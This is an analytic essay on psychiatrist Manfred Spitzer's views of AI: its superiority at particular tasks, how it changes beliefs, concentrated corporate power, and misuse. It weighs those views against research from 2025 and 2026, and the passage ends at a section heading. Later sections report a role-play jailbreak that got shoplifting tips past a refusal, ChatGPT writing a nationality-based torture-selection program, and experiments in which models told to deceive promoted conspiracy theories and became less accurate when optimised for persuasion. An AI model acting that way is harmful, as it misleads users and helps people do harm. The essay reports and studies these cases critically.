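# Manfred Spitzer on artificial intelligence: human superiority, manipulation, power and lost competence

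## Who Spitzer is, and his claim that AI already outperforms people

Manfred Spitzer (born 1958) is a German psychiatrist, neuroscientist and bestselling author, best known for his warnings that screens harm children. Since 2022 he has also often written and lectured about artificial intelligence (AI). He admires its uses in science and medicine but fears its effects on the people who use it. He makes four main claims: AI already outperforms people in many fields, it manipulates what they believe, it concentrates power and invites misuse, and it erodes human ability. The other three depend largely on the first, because few people would let a machine write an essay, make a diagnosis or control a weapon if they thought it would do the job badly.

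Spitzer studied medicine, philosophy and psychology, and has doctorates in the first two. According to his London Speaker Bureau profile, *Prof. Dr. Dr. Manfred Spitzer*, he spent seven years as a senior physician in Heidelberg, taught as a visiting professor at Harvard and in Oregon, and from 1997 to 2025 held the chair of psychiatry at the University of Ulm, where he also ran the psychiatric clinic. He edits *Nervenheilkunde*, a German journal of neurology and psychiatry, and has published editorials on AI in it.

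Spitzer's interest in AI predates his criticism of digital media. In the preface to his main work on the subject, the book *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), he recalls starting to work on neural networks more than thirty years earlier, when a model had a few dozen artificial neurons. He saw them as a tool for understanding the brain. In the 1990s he published on delusions and disordered thinking, and his first popular book, *Geist im Netz* (1996), explained the new neural network research to German readers. He writes that it would never have occurred to him that the richest companies in the world would one day build their business on this technology. The books that made him famous came later, above all *Digitale Demenz* (2012). Its title comes from a term South Korean doctors used for the mental decline that he attributes to heavy use of digital media.

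Spitzer's 2023 book covers ChatGPT, the history of computing, science, medicine, policing, warfare and climate change. Its subtitle translates as "Superior to humans: how AI saves and threatens us". He explains AI through examples and leaves out most of the mathematics because, he argues, one can recognise a frog without knowing the theory of evolution.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a computer model made of many simple connected units, or "neurons", that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths, or "weights", of its connections. Each neuron multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the results, and sends out a 1 if the sum passes a threshold.

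A worked example in Spitzer's *Künstliche Intelligenz* uses only four units to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two inputs connected directly to one output cannot do this. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so its threshold has to be above 0. Each input alone must be strong enough to cross that threshold, so the two together also cross it, and the output is 1 when it should be 0.

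Spitzer solves this by adding a neuron between the inputs and the output. Each input acts on the output with weight 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. The middle neuron has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are active, and it then acts on the output with weight −2. With one active input, the output receives a sum of 1 and fires, but with two it receives 2 − 2 = 0 and does not. The middle neuron represents the fact that both inputs are active, which neither input can represent alone. Large networks stack many such layers, and a computer sets their weights through training. It compares the network's output with the right answer, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples.

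Chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue text. In his April 2023 editorial *ChatGPT*, Spitzer describes how such a model learns which words follow which others and with what probability, even across long stretches of a sentence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, then hired trainers who wrote conversations, playing both the user and the chatbot, and rated the model's answers. Further training on this material made the model's style more human. Spitzer concludes that the model absorbs whatever its texts contain, including falsehoods, prejudices and outdated facts. He also concludes that nobody can look through the model's weights and find out why it gave a particular answer, since GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, has 175 billion of them.

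### What he thinks AI does better

Spitzer had assembled most of his evidence before ChatGPT appeared, in a 2022 article also titled *Künstliche Intelligenz*. It starts with the board game Go, which by his count offers more than 10^171 possibilities, far too many to calculate. AlphaGo, a network from Google's DeepMind, learned from human games, then from games against itself, and in March 2016 outplayed the world's best. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself and beat AlphaGo in 100 out of 100 games.

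Spitzer's example from biology is protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape determines what the protein does. Five decades of laboratory work had determined about 180,000 such structures. In the summer of 2021 DeepMind published predictions for 23,391 human proteins, 98.5% of those known, and Spitzer considers the predictions as accurate as experimental results. He adds that the engineers had to build some elementary geometry into the system, such as the rule that two sides of a triangle together are at least as long as the third, because the network had not learned it by itself.

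In mathematics, he cites Adam Wagner of Tel Aviv University, who used a neural network to search for counterexamples to conjectures about graphs, which are structures of points and connecting lines. Wagner devised a measure of how close each candidate came to refuting a conjecture, and the program discarded the worst candidates and learned from the best. It failed in dozens of cases and succeeded in five, running on a five-year-old laptop. Spitzer thinks AI's achievements are harder to dismiss when a network takes over the role of intuition, as in a DeepMind project on knots. Networks found unsuspected correlations between algebraic and geometric properties of knots, and human mathematicians turned one of these into a theorem and proved it.

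Spitzer's medical examples include networks that judge whether a mark on the skin is cancer, and new antibiotics, which have their own section in the 2023 book. His weakest example is IBM's Project Debater, a machine that collects its own material and builds arguments from it. In 2018 it faced two Israeli debaters. According to the account Spitzer quotes, the audience found it worse at delivery but more informative in both debates, and more persuasive than its opponent only in the second. Spitzer writes both that the machine won debates and that it reached human level, and the record he gives fits the second description better.

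In these cases, AI outperforms people in different ways. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go. AlphaFold, the protein network, did work that laboratories could have done one protein at a time but would never have finished. In the astronomy examples from Spitzer's 2022 article, much of the advantage is speed. One network sorts 14,000 galaxies by shape in under three seconds, though an astronomer he quotes says such networks are not necessarily better than people, since people trained them. But Spitzer also reports discoveries that nobody would have made just by looking at the pictures, because networks detected traces of stages in galaxy development that astronomers could not make out in the data.

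Spitzer links these cases through what he calls artificial intuition, a network's ability to reach good judgements without explicit rules or reasons it can state. He argues that the word "intuition" fits because people do not know how they arrive at what comes to them intuitively, and the same is true of a network. In the book he says it is simply false that people have intuition and AI does not. He goes further by writing "Machines have ideas!" (in translation), a claim he expects many readers to find hard to accept.

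The strength of this claim depends on what "idea" means. If an idea is a new and useful result that nobody programmed in, Wagner's counterexamples qualify, and Wagner said that he would not have found them in hundreds of years. If having an idea requires someone to whom it occurs, the examples are not evidence either way. Spitzer seems to mean the first. A few pages earlier he remarks that AI does not think things over at all, and that designers put pauses into synthetic speech only to make it seem as if it does.

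Spitzer also sees a problem with machine intuition. Nobody may justify a claim in a rational discussion by appealing to intuition, yet users of a network that cannot explain its results have only its intuition to appeal to. In 2022 he thought the danger was smaller than it looked, because people had checked the network's results in every case he had described.

### What "superior" covers

Spitzer argues that AI is superior to people in the sense that it does particular tasks better. The claim could have at least two other meanings, and the book's subtitle fits them too. It could mean that AI is more intelligent in general, so that one would expect it to outperform people at an arbitrary new task, or that AI is an agent with its own aims, which it pursues more effectively than people pursue theirs.

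His wording is mostly careful. In 2022 he wrote that networks are *mitunter* ("sometimes") better than people at recognising patterns in large and complex data. In December 2025, the news site stol.it reported on a talk he gave in South Tyrol, including his view that AI is already superior to human intelligence in many fields, where it takes over people's work and does it better or faster. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it is broader than the 2022 claim about pattern recognition, but "in many fields" still limits it to certain tasks. As evidence he cited how quickly AI finds and combines components for new drugs.

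Spitzer sets aside the question of general intelligence. The book's preface describes some proposed tests, including one from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the coffee test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Researchers have now discussed 204 such tasks, but Spitzer does not believe that asking what AI must do to seem human helps anyone understand it. He is equally reserved about DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could do some 600 different things, and cites a remark by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, that throwing many abilities into one pot does not produce general intelligence. He also argues that any discussion of whether something is conscious must fail as long as nobody knows what consciousness is.

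This means that someone who objects that "AI is not really intelligent" or "AI is not conscious" has not yet contradicted Spitzer. His reasoning may still seem too quick, because people argue productively about whether animals feel pain without a complete theory of pain.

Spitzer denies that AI has agency, at least in the sense that carries responsibility. He writes in the book that machines are not persons and cannot be guilty of anything, and that actions, and with them responsibility, arise only when people use the machines.

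His opinion of ChatGPT in 2023 confirms that he did not think AI was superior in general. He called it a *Plauderroboter*, a chat robot. In the *ChatGPT* editorial, he wrote that it was a matter of luck whether its texts were true, and that it was unusable in science because it invented references. But in a test by researchers in Mainz and Surrey, it repaired 31 of 40 faulty computer programs. Spitzer's conclusion, which has held up better than his verdict on science, was that ChatGPT is very useful where truth does not matter or can be checked at once, for example by running a program.

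### Doctors, jobs and AI

Spitzer applies the claim about tasks most confidently to his own profession, medicine. He told the journalist Edith Moroder in an interview in South Tyrol that AI will change every aspect of medicine, and he is convinced the change will be for the better. He said that most brain scanners already come with AI that supplies a finding along with the image, and that the radiologist only has to look the finding over. He could also imagine a chatbot talking to a new patient for two or three hours and giving the doctor the essentials in a few sentences. He argued that such conversations go better the more experience the doctor has, and that a suitably trained AI could have a billion hours of it. This last step is conjecture, because hours of training data and hours with patients may not be equivalent, and he offered no study that compares them.

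In later statements, he put more weight on cooperation. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published by the German humanist news service hpd, reports that when he opened a symposium in Nuremberg on 2 October 2026, he said dermatology gets the best results when AI makes the first diagnosis and a doctor then gives a second opinion. He also described systems that estimate a patient's risk of death from a chest X-ray, using parts of the image that a doctor would hardly look at, such as the shoulders, which reveal a person's age. He declined to predict what the next ten years of AI will bring.

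He takes the same line on jobs. When *Der Spiegel* forecast in December 2022 that AI would do away with drivers, secretaries, journalists, engineers and lawyers, Spitzer found this too pessimistic. He answered that AI does not replace people, but that people who use AI replace those who do not. He says that experience shows this again and again, but cites no figures. His claim also still allows for job losses. If one lawyer with AI does the work of three without it, a user of AI has replaced non-users, and two lawyers are out of work. By 2026 he himself was listing upheaval in the labour market among the risks.

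### The claim against results from 2025 and 2026

Medicine now has a much better test than the ones Spitzer had in 2022. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, report the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists working with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists per image without AI, and false alarms did not increase.

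The remaining cancers, called "interval cancers", were found between screenings. They were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, screening found about 74 and 26 turned up later. In an equally large group with AI, the same percentages imply about 95 found at screening and 23 later. So most of the additional cancers found at screening would not otherwise have surfaced before the next appointment. Some may be tumours caught years early and others tumours that would never have caused trouble, but we can't tell from these percentages how many there are of each. The trial is good evidence for what Spitzer said in Nuremberg about doctors and AI together, but it can't show that AI is superior to doctors because it didn't compare AI alone with them.

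In mathematics, the evidence has moved further in his favour than he could have expected. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI*. It made no progress on most of them, but mathematicians had not solved them either. A month later, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider (November 2026) in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles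 Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

In Spitzer's examples from 2022, people still supplied the measure of success or the proof, but now AI supplies the proof. His reassurance that people always check the result also needs amending, because software does part of the checking. According to the Xena Project's count in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can verify. This answers his worry about unexplained intuition, at least in mathematics, because it does not matter how a network found a proof if every step is correct. It also largely undermines his judgement that language models are of no use in science.

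Most work has no such checker, and the results there look weaker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the staff standard, 17 points less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck to their first attempts and had trouble telling which findings mattered.

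One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but this evidence is hard to reconcile with general superiority, though it is consistent with superiority at particular tasks. The same generation of models can solve problems that defeated specialists and still fall short of an ordinary employee on other work. The difference seems to depend at least partly on whether a right answer can be recognised as right, as Spitzer argued in 2023.

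Christoph von der Malsburg, a neuroinformatician who spoke at the Nuremberg symposium the day after Spitzer, does not consider current AI systems intelligent in the full sense. In an interview with hpd, published as *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* (2026) ("Current AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands"), he defines intelligence as the successful pursuit of fixed goals in changing circumstances. He counts a squirrel as intelligent because it is born with clear goals and can pursue them anywhere in the wild. He thinks deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, falls short because it lacks abstraction. A child immediately recognizes Grandma in a stick drawing by matching similar details in a similar arrangement. A network works with unstructured sets of features, so people have to supply it with millions of labelled pictures or, for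 robots, billions of demonstrated movements. Von der Malsburg thinks only a new paradigm will fix this, and that the present technology may have to run into a crisis first.

Part of this disagreement is over a word. Spitzer looks at results, while von der Malsburg looks at how a creature acquires its goals, so a system could do very well by one measure and fail by the other. Another part is factual. AlphaGo Zero needed no human examples, but it could learn from the fixed rules of a board game, which a household robot does not have. Von der Malsburg also says that language models cannot apply abstractly formulated principles on their own, which is hard to maintain after the proofs of autumn 2026. Those proofs do not affect his point about robots and the physical world, and Spitzer's examples do not answer it either, because they are all games, texts, images or data. The two men do not disagree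 about aims. Von der Malsburg finds no aims worthy of the name in present systems, and thinks people would be foolish to let AI set its own.

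## Manipulation and disinformation: how he thinks AI changes what people believe

Spitzer's second claim is that AI manipulates what people believe. This can happen even if the machine has no aims of its own, as long as people believe what it tells them. In the second half of an October 2023 editorial, he gives five reasons why they will. First, people see even very simple things as persons. Second, they hold a belief more firmly when its source seems expert. Third, they ask a chatbot when they are uncertain and stop being curious once they have an answer, so later corrections have less effect. Fourth, the answer looks neutral but contains the machine's biases and the user's own. Fifth, AI-written text, including its biases, becomes training data for later models. He concludes that AI helps false beliefs and conspiracy theories to arise and, above all, to persist, and he worries most about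 children.

### Seeing persons in machines

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle moving about. Based only on how the shapes moved, most viewers described a story in which a man (the large triangle) was chasing or threatening a woman (the circle), and a friendlier man (the small triangle) wanted to protect her.

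Clifford Nass, who studied human-machine interaction at Stanford, asked people to rate the performance of a desktop computer. Some typed their ratings into that same computer, while one control group wrote them on paper and another typed them into a different computer. People who answered on the computer they were rating gave it better marks than either control group did. The group that used a different computer rules out the possibility that typing itself makes people more generous. Spitzer thinks people were being polite, just as they criticise a person less harshly to his face.

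Anthropomorphism, treating a thing as if it had human thoughts or feelings, also occurs outside the laboratory. Spitzer reports that half a million people have told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that they love it, that more than 250,000 have proposed marriage, and that "thank you" is among the most common things people say to it. In the 2023 book, he notes that nobody says good morning to a refrigerator. He attributes the difference to small design features. Alexa responds to its name, as a friend would, and a ring of light on the loudspeaker turns towards whoever is speaking.

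This is good evidence that social habits carry over to machines, but neither experiment measured belief. Someone can thank Alexa for a weather report without trusting it. Nass also found that people expect better work from a device they consider a specialist than from one they consider a generalist. That result, which Spitzer mentions only in the book, comes closer to supporting the argument.

### From an answer to a fixed belief

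To get from politeness to belief, Spitzer relies on a short article that the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the computer scientist Abeba Birhane published in *Science* in June 2023. They wrote that people form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when they get information from someone they judge to be confident and knowledgeable. Spitzer translates "confident" as "trustworthy", which obscures the fact that a chatbot's fluent prose sounds confident whether or not it deserves trust.

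People are easiest to influence while they are still forming an opinion, which is when they turn to a search engine. A person who asks a question does not know the answer and is curious about it. An answer reduces both the ignorance and the curiosity. It then becomes part of what the person knows and affects how he or she interprets later information. Spitzer regards this as a feature of all understanding. In 2023 he expected all the large search engines to filter their results through AI within months.

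Spitzer says that a personalised search adds the user's prejudices to those the model absorbed in training. Users, however, think the answer comes from a machine that knows a great deal and has no prejudices because it is only a machine. AI output now floods the internet and becomes training material, so Spitzer expects each generation of models to reinforce the distortions of the last.

The claims about expert sources, curiosity and training data come largely from Kidd and Birhane, whose article reports no new data. They take findings from earlier experiments, for example on how young children learn from people who claim to know a subject, and apply them to chatbots. This is reasonable, but it was a prediction, and they called for studies to test it while the technology was still new. They gave research on children high priority because children know less than adults and anthropomorphise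 technology more. Spitzer repeats the call for research, but a few lines later he cites *Science* as having shown how dangerous chatbots in schools are, which a call for studies cannot support.

Spitzer writes that the mechanism rests on an unhealthy interaction between artificial and human intelligence, and most of the steps do describe human habits that are much older than computers. But if a chatbot's first answer is correct, its apparent expertise and the user's satisfied curiosity will also protect a true belief. Whether AI spreads error therefore depends on how often its answers are wrong, and the editorial gives no figure for that.

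### Fabricated interviews and pictures

Spitzer also describes cases in which people used AI to deceive. On 15 April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* announced "the first interview" (translated) with Michael Schumacher, the Formula 1 champion, who had not appeared in public for years. The magazine remarked at the foot of the page that the interview sounded deceptively real, but revealed only inside that AI had generated his answers. The publisher apologised to the family and dismissed the editor-in-chief. At about the same time, people shared AI-generated pictures of the Pope in a down jacket and of Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin under arrest. Spitzer thinks such pictures manipulate people easily because viewers feel they can see for themselves what happened.

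The five-step argument does not explain these cases very well. A chatbot user knows that a machine is answering, while people fooled by the Schumacher interview believed that a man had spoken. The deception relied on an older trust in print and photography, and Spitzer expects people to get used to trusting photographs less. That would make fakes less effective, though people would presumably trust genuine pictures less too.

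The book's tenth chapter, "Social consequences: prejudice, manipulation and the loss of truth and homework" (translated), has a section that treats radicalisation as a business model, followed by one headed "Less truth, privacy and democracy". The business is probably advertising, since Spitzer writes in the preface that the richest technology companies use neural networks to analyse the behaviour of much of humanity, person by person, partly to target advertisements. In the editorial, he adds that chatbots can quickly send out an avalanche of disinformation tailored to particular groups.

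### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

If Spitzer is right that settled beliefs resist correction, committed conspiracy theorists should be the hardest people to persuade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each account into a statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with the model, which tried to refute their particular evidence, while a control group talked with it about something unrelated. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and all participants knew they were talking to an AI.

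Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The reductions had not changed significantly ten days or two months later. Belief fell by about 6 points even among participants who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

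These point figures come from the original manuscript, before the researchers corrected their data. In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the average reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

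Many of the other studies involve the original researchers, so the independent work is reassuring. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations with AI lowered their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong, and confidence fell most among the strongest believers. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand reports a similar effect among 1,224 people who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those who began with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably.

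So a good argument can change a settled belief, at least when it addresses the believer's own reasons. This counts against a strong version of Spitzer's claim about late correction. But the change lasted two months, roughly as he would predict for an answer from a machine, although in this case the answer was true.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the 2024 study, people who trusted generative AI changed their minds more, as Spitzer's argument implies. But the estimated reduction in belief was still about 7 to 14 points among those with minimal trust. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, in an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, the effect held whether they thought they were talking to a human or to an AI. The organisation infers that compelling messages matter most. This result is compatible with Nass's work, in which participants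 also knew they were dealing with a computer. If people respond to machines as they do to other people, the label should make little difference.

Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, complicates the idea that a chatbot's answer simply looks neutral. US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate, and how credible they found its answers was related mainly to their prior views and experience. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus, and those who were familiar with ChatGPT, found the answers more credible. These are correlations, but they suggest that some users do not give ChatGPT the authority Spitzer expects.

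### When someone tells the chatbot to mislead

In the debunking studies, researchers had told the model to argue against false beliefs, but a model in everyday use may not have that instruction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, therefore told the model to argue either for a conspiracy theory or against it, and their prompts allowed it to lie. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with the model about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. Their uncertainty makes them much closer to the user Spitzer has in mind than the committed believers are.

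The chatbot succeeded both at promoting the conspiracy theory and at arguing against it. Across several leading models, the truth had no consistent advantage. People whose chatbot had promoted the theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and afterwards reported more trust in AI, than people whose chatbot had argued against it. These results are the best experimental support for Spitzer's fear, since uncertain people accepted falsehoods from a machine.

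Other results from the same experiments go against him. Later corrections reversed the effect, although on his account the misleading first answer should have settled the question. Large changes of mind were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. Simply telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Debunking greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the misleading conversations had little effect on them. That bears indirectly on his feedback loop, because later models learn partly from posts like these. Nobody in these experiments followed a falsehood from one generation of models to the next, so the loop remains a conjecture.

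A study of political opinions gives a better idea of the size of such effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They measured agreement with a position before and after, and compared the result with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is a durable change, but Spitzer had written as if beliefs acquired from AI would last practically for ever.

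Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which worries Spitzer and many others, added only 0.43 percentage points on average. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped much more, shifting opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as that of a much larger commercial model.

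The team checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. This gives Spitzer's argument a mechanism he did not describe. People respond to a large supply of apparent facts, and a developer or campaigner who optimises a model for persuasion gets more of these, a larger share of them false. This works even if the machine does not seem human and has very little information about the person it is talking to.

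### A rumour, worked through

Suppose that two days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, a user reads that it was a hoax and asks a chatbot whether that is true. If Spitzer is right, the user will be open to persuasion because they are uncertain, and will take the chatbot's fluent reply as expert and impartial. If the reply supports the rumour, the user will stop looking, and a careful newspaper report that a friend sends the next week will come too late to change their mind.

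The experiments suggest that the outcome depends on how the chatbot behaves. If it argues from accurate information, the early timing makes the user more likely to reach the truth. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test of this situation with 789 US adults in the days after the shooting. Those with conspiratorial views had a five-turn conversation designed to weaken those views. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon have shown that chatbots can counter such theories before they become entrenched. If somebody has told the chatbot to promote the rumour, the user will probably come to believe it more, and like the chatbot for it. Even then, the friend's newspaper report has a good chance of changing the user's mind, since corrections worked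 in the 2026 experiments.

Spitzer's point about the user's own bias also applies when the user insists on the rumour. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports on a test that repeated the same false statement to seven language models within a conversation. Depending on the model, they affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it. If responses were independent, a user who repeated the rumour ten times would get at least one confirmation, which is all a user who wants a yes needs, in about 73% of conversations with the worst model and less than 1% with the best. Real responses are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the chance of getting a confirmation depends heavily on the model.

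The 2024 shooting study and the British persuasion study recruited adults, who have some knowledge of the world to draw on when they argue with a chatbot, so the experiments do not show how a ten-year-old would respond. Spitzer's reasons for thinking that children are more vulnerable are plausible, and more so given the finding that even adults trust a misleading chatbot. But a child with few fixed beliefs might also accept a correction more quickly, and the evidence from adults supports Spitzer's argument least on the question of correction.

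## Concentrated power, misuse, and the comparison with AI safety research

Spitzer opens his October 2023 editorial with power and turns to belief later. His third claim is that AI gives a few companies great influence and puts dangerous abilities within reach of anyone who wants them. His account of the companies follows a single article, *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023). Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind.

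### A handful of companies

The article begins in an imagined 2035. AI systems run hospitals and fight each other in court, new cures appear daily, terrorists have cyberweapons that evolve, and white-collar workers are losing their jobs en masse. Spitzer's German version replaces "white-collar workers" with lawyers, doctors and senior employees. He finds the scenario quite plausible, though he thinks people would have laughed at it a year earlier. His view is odd because, in the book he finished that July, he had called a very similar forecast in *Der Spiegel* too pessimistic.

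The argument has four steps. A trained model is only a huge collection of numbers, so it is easy to copy or steal. Few countries can afford to develop the most advanced models, so most will depend on a handful of companies and on the states that lead in AI. The US and China will not pause, because each fears the other's lead more than it fears the technology. The last step, the "AI power paradox", is that AI changes so fast that it becomes harder to regulate the longer governments wait.

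The first two steps are in tension, since a few companies can't keep power to themselves if anyone can copy their models. Bremmer and Suleyman partly answer this by pointing out that copying takes time. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had models that performed as well at less than a sixtieth of the size. So a few companies may control the newest models while criminals use models a few years older.

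Spitzer is mostly reporting here. He himself says that the two authors are right about the speed of development, and he calls their thoughts on the companies both disturbing and worth considering. He offers no further evidence for these thoughts and changes some of them in retelling them.

The biggest change is to the claim about speed. Spitzer writes that AI performance grew tenfold every year for ten years, while computer performance doubles every 18 to 24 months. The article's figure is for the computation used to train the most powerful models. A company can increase that computation tenfold by buying more chips or running them for longer, and the resulting model need not be ten times better at anything. Over ten years, tenfold annual growth gives a factor of ten billion (Bremmer and Suleyman give five billion, or about 9.3-fold a year), while doubling every two years gives a factor of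 32. It is unclear what it would mean for a network to be ten billion times better at recognising skin cancer. The growth in computation is better evidence for the point about which countries can afford to compete than for any claim about performance.

Spitzer also writes that private companies will largely determine the development of AI, whatever politicians in Beijing, Washington or Brussels do. Bremmer and Suleyman name only Brussels and Washington, because they think China has tied its technology companies to the state and may keep some control. They also disclose that Suleyman was then running an AI company, Inflection AI. This is relevant because they want companies to take part when governments make the rules. Spitzer introduces him only as a co-founder and former head of DeepMind.

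Companies certainly have the advantage in funding. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in the US exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

But governments can still overrule them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Spitzer had described export controls as a way to keep graphics processors from China, but here the US government used them on an American company's models. His own book reports a counterexample from March 2023, when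 Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked.

So the claim that companies decide regardless of governments is too strong, at least about what they may sell, though they still decide what to build. Government intervention also doesn't remove the worry about concentrated power if a few officials now make the decision out of public view. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

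### Worrying about people

The editorial then discusses two public warnings. In March 2023 about 1,300 experts signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Spitzer describes it as a demand for an immediate stop to the development and use of AI, along with a six-month pause. The letter called only for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, during which developers would work out safety protocols. In May more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind, signed a 22-word statement. It called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

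Spitzer wonders how experts arrive at this, and asks why AI that improves weather forecasts or diagnoses should lead to a world war or a pandemic. His question slightly misreads the statement, whose signatories named war and pandemics as risks on a similar scale and did not say that AI would cause them. He thinks we should worry less about AI than about what people could use it for, which is the editorial's central distinction.

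One reason is that he sees AI as a tool, which is not to blame for what people do with it. He told Moroder that it helps experts in many fields work better. The other reason is practical and comes from Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford. She says it is easy to keep AI out of critical systems, and that intelligent engineers should be able to follow an instruction not to connect the red button directly to AI.

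Spitzer found her remarks in the *New Scientist* article *Forget human extinction* (Russon, 2023), which calls the extinction warnings suspiciously vague. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had already urged people to recognise science fiction presented as science and to deal with today's problems. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes the objection more cautiously, granting that the chance of a future system going rogue may have risen but holding that other risks are as important and much more urgent.

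Spitzer's examples of misuse in the editorial include fraud, cyberattacks, and malicious software that non-programmers write with a chatbot's help. In one of the book's stranger examples, ChatGPT, just after its release, refused to explain shoplifting but produced a list of tips when a user asked for a dialogue between an AI and a villain. In another, the neuroscientist Steven Piantadosi asked it for a program to decide whether to torture people based on their country of origin. ChatGPT wrote one that selected people from North Korea, Syria, Iran and Sudan. OpenAI later blocked requests of this kind.

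Spitzer presents the torture program as an example of people using chatbots irresponsibly. It is also an example of a company failing to get the behaviour it wanted from its own product, because OpenAI had spent millions of dollars training ChatGPT not to produce hatred or violence. The user's intentions don't explain why the model wrote the program when asked.

### Weapons and the red button

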